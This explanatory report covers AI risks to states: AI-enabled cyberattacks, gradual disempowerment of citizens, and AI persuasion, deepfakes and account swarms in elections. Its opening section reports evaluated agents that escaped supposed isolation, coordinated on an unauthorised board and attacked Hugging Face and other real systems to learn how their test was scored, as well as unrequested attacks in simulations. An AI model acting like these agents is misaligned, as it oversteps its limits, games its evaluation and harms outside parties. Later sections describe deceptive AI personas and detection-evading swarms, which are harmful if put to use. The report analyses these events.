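Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and in 2026 some of them attacked real systems that nobody had told them to attack. In the best-documented case, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, says the intrusion reached a live network through previously unknown flaws. The established harm is a breach at a technology company, and nobody lost electricity, medical care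 or benefits.

The evidence of harm to governments is weaker. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer, meaning they at least looked for weaknesses. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra's five-hour, $50 attack, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN says agents attacked the US sites and Australia's health ministry, but reports no damage to either.

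*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during one of AISI's cyber tests, and that AISI paused its riskiest evaluations until it had improved its security.

These incidents began in tests of hacking ability, where developers often loosen safeguards and give agents tools for attack, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would do the same. But in a simulation that AISI reported in September, an early version of the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, completed an unrequested attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters for that test too.

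### What states and criminals have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its AI model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators chose the targets and told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The group got into only a small number of its targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. China denied involvement, and outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for them to check its claims. Even by Anthropic's account, the attackers stole information but did not stop any services.

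A year later, an attack did stop some public services. On 26 November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an attempt to get into its systems and took down a range of online services as a precaution. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) says the site for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, was back by 2 December, but those for pensions and disability payments were not. The department said it was paying benefits as normal, but Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) says some claimants reported late or missing payments. It also says 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines.

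AI's role in the attack is unclear. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called it "an AI-enabled attack", while his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. Neither explained what the AI had done. The government had named no suspect, and the department had found no evidence that customers' data was lost.

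More attackers seem to be using AI. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC's finding that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and could do nothing ordinary attackers could not, though they were faster, more persistent and cheaper.

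### Can a cyberattack disable a state?

A failure spreads when one service depends on another, or when several share a supplier. In June 2024, criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The attack did not harm the hospitals' own buildings or staff, but the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital trust later found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in late 2026 British meat suppliers found their fridges warming overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets use across Europe.

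How far a failure spreads to other services depends largely on how long it lasts. A mobile phone mast may have a few hours of battery power and a hospital a few days of generator fuel, so both could keep working through a two-hour power cut but not a two-week one. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff limited the damage to other services by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand, which restored power within hours, although the utilities' computers took much longer to repair.

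In April 2022 a criminal gang called Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. The attack spread to nearly 30 public bodies and disabled the tax and customs systems. The government refused to pay. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on 8 May, his first day in office. On 31 May a second gang attacked the agency that runs the public hospitals. Goods piled up at the ports, thousands of teachers received the wrong pay or none, and hospitals rescheduled tens of thousands of appointments.

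But the state did not collapse, and one elected president handed power to another during the attack. Customs officers used paper and email, and the finance ministry paid most salaries by repeating an earlier payroll. The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft sent experts or software. The tax and customs systems were running again in June, about two months after the attack began, but health records took longer to restore.

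Costa Rica, a small country, recovered after two gangs attacked it in quick succession in 2022, which suggests that a cyberattack can't easily disable a state. But it relied on help from allies whose own systems were working. If AI let attackers do the same to thirty countries in one month, the experts who helped Costa Rica would be busy with attacks on their own countries. States that have automated more of their work since 2022 may also find it harder to go back to working on paper.

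### Attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending with a given technology. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws, but an attacker needs only one that works, while a defender has to fix them all. Fixing a flaw also takes longer than finding it, because someone must write the repair, test it and install it on every machine. Hospitals and power companies run old equipment that the manufacturers no longer update or that staff cannot easily switch off to install repairs.

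Defenders have some advantages in the long run. They can search their code for flaws before they release it, they have source code that attackers often lack, and each repair protects every user who installs it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that better tools for finding flaws could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

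A simple model shows why, and what could prevent it. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. When defenders find a flaw they issue a fix, and an office installs it in time with probability *q*. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use against that office is:

Usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p × q)

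| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (*p*) | Usable flaws if the office installs every fix in time (*q* = 1) | Usable flaws if it installs half of them in time (*q* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 50.0 |

In this simplified model, as the tools improve, an office that installs every fix goes through a dangerous period and then becomes safer than it was at the start, while an office that installs half of them or fewer only becomes less safe. Real software is more complicated. If attackers and defenders use the same AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. New code brings new flaws, and a published fix can show attackers what to look for in offices that have not installed it. But the simplified model suggests that for an old public system, the speed of repair matters more than who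 has the better AI.

Recent evidence fits this. The NCSC found that AI-assisted attackers use old weaknesses, so many of their victims could have fixed the flaws beforehand. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap". The security company Mandiant estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018–19, but five days in 2023. Haigh now tells organisations to fix flaws within hours. A hospital that updates its machines once a month cannot do that without money and staff it probably lacks.

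Counts of attacks don't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining, because they rise when attackers try more often as well as when they succeed more often. Better measures would be the share of attempts that succeed, and how long public bodies take to install a fix compared with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw. If defenders are gaining, repeated AI searches of the same mature software should also find fewer serious flaws each time. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges. If models that beat Zero Energy start failing against a competent security team with its own AI, that would be the best evidence so far that defence can keep up.

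### Could a cyberattack alone cause a catastrophe?

No known cyberattack has come close to killing people on a catastrophic scale. An attack would probably have to cut electricity or water to a very large population for months to do so. Hurricane Maria caused power outages that long in Puerto Rico in 2017. Some customers waited almost 11 months for power, and researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months, about 0.09% of the population. At that rate, an attack would have to affect more than three billion people to kill three million, roughly the number of deaths that Chin's definition of a catastrophe requires.

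The comparison is rough and could overstate or understate the deaths from a cyberattack. The hurricane also wrecked roads and houses, which a cyberattack would not do. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and engineers from outside, and a continent without power might not. If water treatment, food distribution and hospitals all failed at once and no outside help arrived, the death rate could be many times higher than Puerto Rico's.

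For that to happen, attackers would have to do more than lock computers, because staff can restore data from backups and run some equipment by hand. They would need to damage machinery that takes months or years to replace, in many places at once, and in ways that repair crews could not work around. None of the tests or incidents of 2026 comes close to this. Criminals and spies would usually not benefit from such destruction, because criminals want victims who can pay and spies want targets that keep producing secrets. A hostile state might want the destruction, but it would risk retaliation and damage to an economy it depends on. These risks would not deter a group that wanted mass death, so the spread of downloadable models matters more than the GTG-1002 campaign might suggest.

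A catastrophe caused by a cyberattack alone looks possible but very unlikely with current AI models. A smaller attack could more plausibly make another catastrophe worse, for example by shutting down hospitals during an epidemic. An attack could also start a different kind of catastrophe if it reached nuclear command systems, gave a small group control of military AI, or led a government to blame the wrong country for a blackout.

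## What happens when states need their citizens less

A government can stop serving its people without losing any power. It may collect taxes better than before and still hold elections on schedule, while its leaders have less and less reason to care what voters want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could bring this about in small steps, without a coup or a machine rebellion. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces the people these systems relied on.

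### The argument step by step

Applied to the state, the argument runs as follows:

1. Governments serve people partly because they need their taxes, labour and cooperation. Elections are the visible check on a government, but this dependence restrains it too, even in a dictatorship.
2. AI may become able to do most of the work that people now do, including the work of officials, soldiers and police.
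3. Companies and governments that keep people in those jobs will fall behind rivals that use AI, so most will switch.
4. Governments will then get less of their money and power from ordinary people, and will have less incentive to educate them, protect their rights or listen to them. Elections may continue, but ignoring the voters will cost less.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, in culture and in politics will make one another worse.
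6. If the losses go far enough, people will be unable to command resources or change what happens to them, and they will have no way back.

History partly supports the claim that depending on citizens restrains governments. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers often extended schooling and the vote. But rulers have also treated people terribly while depending heavily on them. Being needed helps people most when they can leave or refuse to work. After the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, serfdom declined in much of the west, but landlords in the east later tightened it.

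Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable or grow richer through shares, benefits or a basic income, but they control a shrinking part of the economy, and their politicians rely on AI to draft and interpret the law. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or they live under a state that treats them as a nuisance. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, since economic growth, crime rates and public services might all look better than today.

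Politics and the economy affect each other, so damage to one can spread to the other instead of being corrected by it. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to sway both governments and public attitudes. An AI company could likewise lobby against a tax on AI and use the untaxed profits to replace more workers, who would then have less money for political campaigns and less power to strike. If people also got most of their news and companionship from AI systems, they might find it harder to organise. Taxing AI profits to support the unemployed could ease the economic harm, but it would also give the government leverage over people who had lost the bargaining power that came from their work.

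### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A state that taxes skilled workers gains from good schools and fair courts. If AI did the skilled work, the state would gain more from data centres and power stations. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but nobody powerful would have an incentive to fund the schools.

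The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with great mineral wealth to stay poor and badly governed. Many of these countries are rentier states, which fund themselves largely with income from a resource instead of taxes on their people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways such income could protect a dictatorship. People who pay little tax may demand less say over how the government spends its money. The government can also use its oil income to buy support or pay for more police.

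Oil income does not always lead rulers to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers see to their own survival. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a Marxist-led rebellion, which gave him a reason to win people over.

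A ruler who does not need people's taxes may still spend heavily on them if he fears them. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because it could also staff the army and the bureaucracy, and it will not run out.

### What oil did to democracy

Ross tested the link between oil and dictatorship with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each state's oil exports, as a share of its economy, with its score for democracy five years later on a scale from 0 to 10. He allowed for the state's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Depending on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the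 income goes to private owners.

Oil did less damage to democracy in richer countries. In Ross's model, a new field that exports $10 billion of oil a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. He saw no such harm from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Kuwait differs from Denmark in much more than oil. Researchers often address this with fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time, as in Niu's study of AI incidents. Ross reports in a footnote that his oil result loses statistical significance when he uses fixed effects.

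Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made that kind of comparison with data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and in many of their tests the countries became more democratic. Latin America fits their view, because Thad Dunning found that the region's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, as reported in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*.

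In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data. They found no evidence that oil hindered democracy before about 1980, but a strong negative effect afterwards, even with fixed effects. Between 1980 and 2002, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them.

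Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but the reply is convincing. The theory is about money that reaches the government, so years when foreign companies took the profit are a poor test of it. This suggests that who collects the profits from AI may matter as much as how large they are.

The oil studies are much less informative about rich democracies. They mostly examine whether dictatorships become democratic, whereas the fear about AI is that working democracies will decay. Norway was already a rich democracy when it found oil. Advocates of the comparison sometimes overstate it. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens, or chunks of data, that AI models process, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. But the comparison may also understate the danger from AI, because every oil state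 has still needed soldiers, officials and labourers, and there is no historical example of a state that needed almost nobody.

### Are workers losing their share?

The argument is weak unless AI makes workers less important to the economy. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share of output in businesses outside farming was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share had been falling since about 2000, long before language models, so AI cannot explain most of the decline. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites earlier work by Matthew Rognlie, who traced much of the rise in capital's share to housing and to companies raising prices further above their costs. The paper describes the evidence that AI has displaced workers across the whole economy as mixed.

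The clearest signs that AI is replacing workers are among the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to study jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, where it can do much of the work. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Drago and Laine predict this pattern, in which companies stop hiring juniors before they dismiss senior staff. But the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, studied the whole American labour market in 2025 and found no discernible disruption since the release of ChatGPT.

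Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker. If automation cuts the share from 60% to 50% but raises output per worker from $100,000 to $130,000, the average wage rises from $60,000 to $65,000. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrial economies it covers. The estimate assumes competitive markets, so it might not hold if a few AI companies could keep their prices high. If it does hold, workers could grow richer while their contribution became a smaller part of the economy, as would happen in the early stages of relative disempowerment.

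### A poorer state or a richer one

The United States shows how a lower labour share could affect a government's revenue. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the federal government raised about $5.2 trillion in the year to September 2025, including $1.75 trillion from payroll taxes, which fall mainly on wages, and $2.66 trillion from individual income taxes. Wages make up roughly two-thirds of the income on American tax returns. If they also account for two-thirds of income tax, taxes on wages supply about 67% of federal revenue. For simplicity, the table counts corporate tax and the rest of income tax as tax on capital.

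Suppose labour's share of income falls by a quarter, from 54% to 40.5%, and tax rates on wages do not change.

| Case | Taxes on wages | Taxes on capital | Other revenue | Total | Wages' share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2025 | $3.52 trillion | $1.34 trillion | $0.38 trillion | $5.24 trillion | 67% |
| Taxes on capital raise the same amount as before | $2.64 trillion | $1.34 trillion | $0.38 trillion | $4.36 trillion | 61% |
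| Tax rates on capital stay the same and capital income grows | $2.64 trillion | $1.73 trillion | $0.38 trillion | $4.75 trillion | 56% |
| As above, and the whole economy is 30% larger | $3.43 trillion | $2.25 trillion | $0.38 trillion | $6.06 trillion | 57% |

If the economy does not grow, the government loses between 9% and 17% of its revenue. If AI makes the economy 30% larger, revenue rises by 16%, even though workers' total earnings fall slightly.

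A poorer state and a richer one would probably treat their citizens differently. The poorer state would have to cut services or raise taxes, and could become less able to handle an emergency. But it would also need its remaining taxpayers more. Ross cites a study of Jordan, where demands for political representation grew after foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s. The intelligence curse describes the richer state, which could afford to help its citizens but would have less reason to.

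Even in the richer case, wages supply more than half of federal revenue. On the same assumptions, labour's share would have to fall to about 35% before that stopped being true. A fall of a quarter in labour's share would be a huge economic change, but the US government would still depend on taxing wages much more than Saudi Arabia's, which relies on oil. Countries without large AI companies are more likely to end up with a poorer state, because the profits from replacing their workers would go abroad, as the profits from oil once did.

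### Votes, rights and redistribution

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and could redistribute money to those who lose their jobs. Governments already look after many people whose work they do not need. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support older Americans, take more than a third of federal spending. Retired people vote in large numbers, and workers expect to retire one day.

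That is good evidence that votes have power of their own. But today's pensioners live among workers who pay the taxes and staff the offices, and who would be angry if the government abandoned their parents. Nobody knows whether votes would protect a whole population that had lost its economic leverage. Votes may also have less influence than they appear to. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions in 2014 and found that average citizens had little independent influence when wealthy people wanted something else. Critics replied that average and wealthy citizens agree on most questions.

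Constitutional rights might protect people even after they lose the bargaining power that won them those rights. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models a game in which an elite decides how much to share and everyone else can revolt. Suppose people expect to gain $30 each from a revolt, after allowing for the danger and the chance of failure. The elite offers them each benefits worth $30, and nobody revolts. If better surveillance cuts the expected gain to $5, the offer falls to $5. Because the threat of revolt comes and goes, people cannot trust promises that an elite makes only during unrest, so they demand things that are harder to take back, such as the vote and constitutional rights. In this account, those rights can still protect people when the threat of revolt is weak, but only if people keep up the political work of defending them.

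The same reasoning favours deciding early how to share the income from AI. *Position* recommends that governments pass its token tax before they lose the incentive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes taxing AI services to pay rebates to the public, and suggests giving people a new form of economic leverage to replace the power to withhold their labour. Norway invests its oil profits in a national fund, but a parliament could in principle spend such a fund or change its rules. Owning shares directly might be safer for people than relying on a yearly budget, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's warning that ownership may not be enough either. England's landed aristocrats had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

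Money also replaces only part of what people lose with a job. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines the loss of status and purpose as a possible reason why benefits have not stopped workers displaced by technology from turning to populist parties. A basic income could therefore keep people fed and still leave them angry enough to support leaders who weaken the courts.

### Resistance and delay

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that writers on gradual disempowerment describe only the feedback that makes matters worse, so society in their scenarios slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, some countries to adopt AI much more slowly than others, and conflict to break out before AI can replace most workers, partly because people will react to what they expect AI to do. Any of these developments could stop or reverse the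 trend.

This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment is the default. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they mostly assume that competition will defeat it. According to the American figures above, workers still supply about two-thirds of federal revenue, so they could resist with considerable leverage if they acted soon. But Jedlička does not show that they would win, or that the conflict would leave democratic institutions stronger.

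AI may also spread slowly. Drago and Laine list regulation, cost, trade unions and sceptical managers among the obstacles. Delay gives legislatures time to act, but it can also create false confidence. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy that relies partly on workers' savings to finance investment. As labour income falls towards zero, those savings shrink and, other things being equal, the benefit of reducing reliance on them rises. In the model, reliance stays constant until that benefit exceeds zero, then starts to fall. The model cannot predict whether or when a real economy would reach that point, but it shows why a long period of stability might not last.

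### When the loss becomes permanent

Like a tyranny, gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent and extended across humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets the standard that people must have lost any realistic means of regaining their influence, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. There is no evidence yet that AI has permanently disempowered the people of any country.

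The argument that citizens would permanently lose influence depends heavily on competition between countries. If one country kept people in charge and grew more slowly as a result, a rival that handed more decisions to AI might overtake it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that limits on AI's role will mostly delay the loss of influence, and will work poorly unless many countries adopt them. They also suggest using AI to strengthen people's influence, for example through AI delegates that argue for a person's interests in negotiations too fast or complex for that person to follow.

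Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Every year, a finance ministry could publish the share of its revenue that comes from taxes on wages. Judging by the American figures, that share would give years of warning if AI replaced workers gradually, but very little if most of the change came at once.

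## Elections, persuasion and public trust

If people lost their economic leverage over the state, they would depend more on their votes. Elections let people replace a government without violence, as long as voters can make up their own minds and the losers accept the result. AI could interfere with both. Chatbots could persuade voters, fabricated recordings could mislead them, and networks of AI-run accounts could make a fringe opinion look popular. Once voters know about these techniques, politicians can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Experiments provide strong evidence that chatbots can change opinions, but there is very little evidence that AI has changed the result of a national election.

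### Persuasion in conversation

To use a persuasive chatbot, a campaign needs a language model, an instruction to argue for one side, and people willing to talk to it. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested such chatbots during three real campaigns. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans each talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect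 in the American experiment remained a month later.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The average chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, people retained 36% to 42% of the initial change.

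Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, but it also made the model's claims less accurate. Fact-checks rated 62% of claims from a newer version of GPT-4o as accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with a different one. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive replies from a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched an older version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without going through a company that might refuse.

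*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) tested AI against people skilled at persuasion, including competitive debaters. Across four experiments, 6,923 people in Britain took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

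| Who did the persuading | Change in opinion compared with the control group (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

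The effects had mostly faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Compared with a neutral chat, the chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised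 with the cause. An election campaign might therefore gain more by using a chatbot to get its own supporters to vote than by using it to change people's opinions.

### From an experiment to an election

Participants in the experiments were paid to complete a political conversation, but real voters can leave one and also hear from the other side. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants in the American experiment also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Most of those whose views the AI shifted in that experiment still planned to vote as before. For example, someone who rates Harris at 14 instead of 10 out of 100 will probably still vote for Trump.

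A rough calculation shows how much depends on getting people to talk. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* gives an estimate by David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, that about one in 25 American participants reported a change in how they intended to vote. Suppose a campaign invites a million opposing voters to chat with its bot and 2% accept:

- 20,000 people have the conversation.
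- 800 of them change their intention.
- If a third of those changes last until election day, about 267 people switch sides.
- Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by about 533 votes.

That is almost exactly the margin of 537 votes by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000. A shift that small would not change the result of most elections. If all million voters accepted, the margin would move by nearly 27,000 votes, but no campaign could expect that. The calculation also assumes that the other side does nothing, and a rival with its own chatbot could cancel much of the effect.

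For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. Advertising reaches people who did not ask for it, so it can change more votes in total than conversations can, even if each exposure has a smaller effect.

### Fabricated audio and video

To deceive voters with a fake recording, someone needs samples of a person's voice or face, cheap software and a way to spread the result. If the deception works, voters believe that a candidate said or did something they didn't, or they follow false instructions. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to stay at home. Biden won the primary easily, and the Federal Communications Commission later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had commissioned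 the call, $6 million.

Fake videos can deceive people, but about as well as fake audio or text can. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented Americans with a made-up scandal as video, audio or text. The video convinced over 40% of those who saw it, and the audio and text versions did about as well. A fake can fail because the victim denies it quickly, because reporters can check where the candidate was, or because the people who want to believe it already dislike the candidate. Fakes are most dangerous just before a vote, when there is little time to respond.

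Candidates also use synthetic media openly. According to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025), Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan used a clone of his voice to give speeches from prison. A ban on all synthetic media would have prevented those speeches, while his opponents could still have campaigned in person.

### Dismissing real evidence as fake

In August 2024, Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fake, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a politician gets from such a claim. Politicians can exploit voters' doubt in this way without anyone making a fake, as long as voters know that convincing fakes exist.

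*The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested whether politicians can regain support by dismissing true stories as misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. The statement won back some support when participants had only read about the scandal, but did little when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before today's video generators existed, so people may now be more likely to believe a politician who dismisses a real video.

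General distrust could do more damage than any single lie. In a 2020 experiment with 2,005 British adults, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that a political deepfake left more people uncertain than deceived, and that the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. People who trust nothing are harder to fool, but a journalist has more trouble convincing them that an official took a bribe. The liar's dividend is weakest when several people independently saw or filmed the same event, as at Detroit's airport.

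### Networks of AI-run accounts

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could remove the main limits on older propaganda networks. Human operators are expensive and get tired, and accounts that repeat the same slogans are easy to spot. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that paid people to run fake accounts, tried to influence Americans on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout.

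Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Such agents might spend months discussing football or childcare in different communities before they all start posting doubts about the electoral commission. Readers would see many apparently independent people reach the same conclusion, which could sway them because people often base their opinions on what others around them seem to think. Detection software looks for accounts that behave too much alike, so agents with different habits and styles would be harder to catch. The operator could also test thousands of messages and keep those that worked, or use the agents to harass a journalist until she stopped writing.

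Each part of this is plausible, and some parts have already worked. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments in a debating forum on Reddit. The accounts posed as people with invented lives, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, and the forum's users did not realise they were AI until the researchers told its moderators. The researchers claimed the comments changed minds several times as often as human ones, but they dropped plans to publish after an outcry, so nobody has properly reviewed the result.

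Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms running influence campaigns at scale. They expect mixed operations first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge and AI supplying volume, translation and believable characters. In one state-backed campaign they cite, the operators published more articles after adopting AI, and readers in an experiment found the articles no less credible.

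A successful swarm would be hard to see, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, and the claim is hard to disprove. Platforms could partly settle the question by letting outside researchers plant harmless test swarms and count how many the platform catches. A swarm still has to create accounts, get past identity checks and find an audience. In the parts of Africa that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues discuss, only 36% of people used the internet in 2025 and radio was the most common source of news. That limits a swarm's direct reach, although the people online include many of the journalists and officials everyone else hears from.

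### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared that he had spent nothing. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president published intelligence documents, and on 6 December, after second-round voting had begun abroad, the court annulled the whole election.

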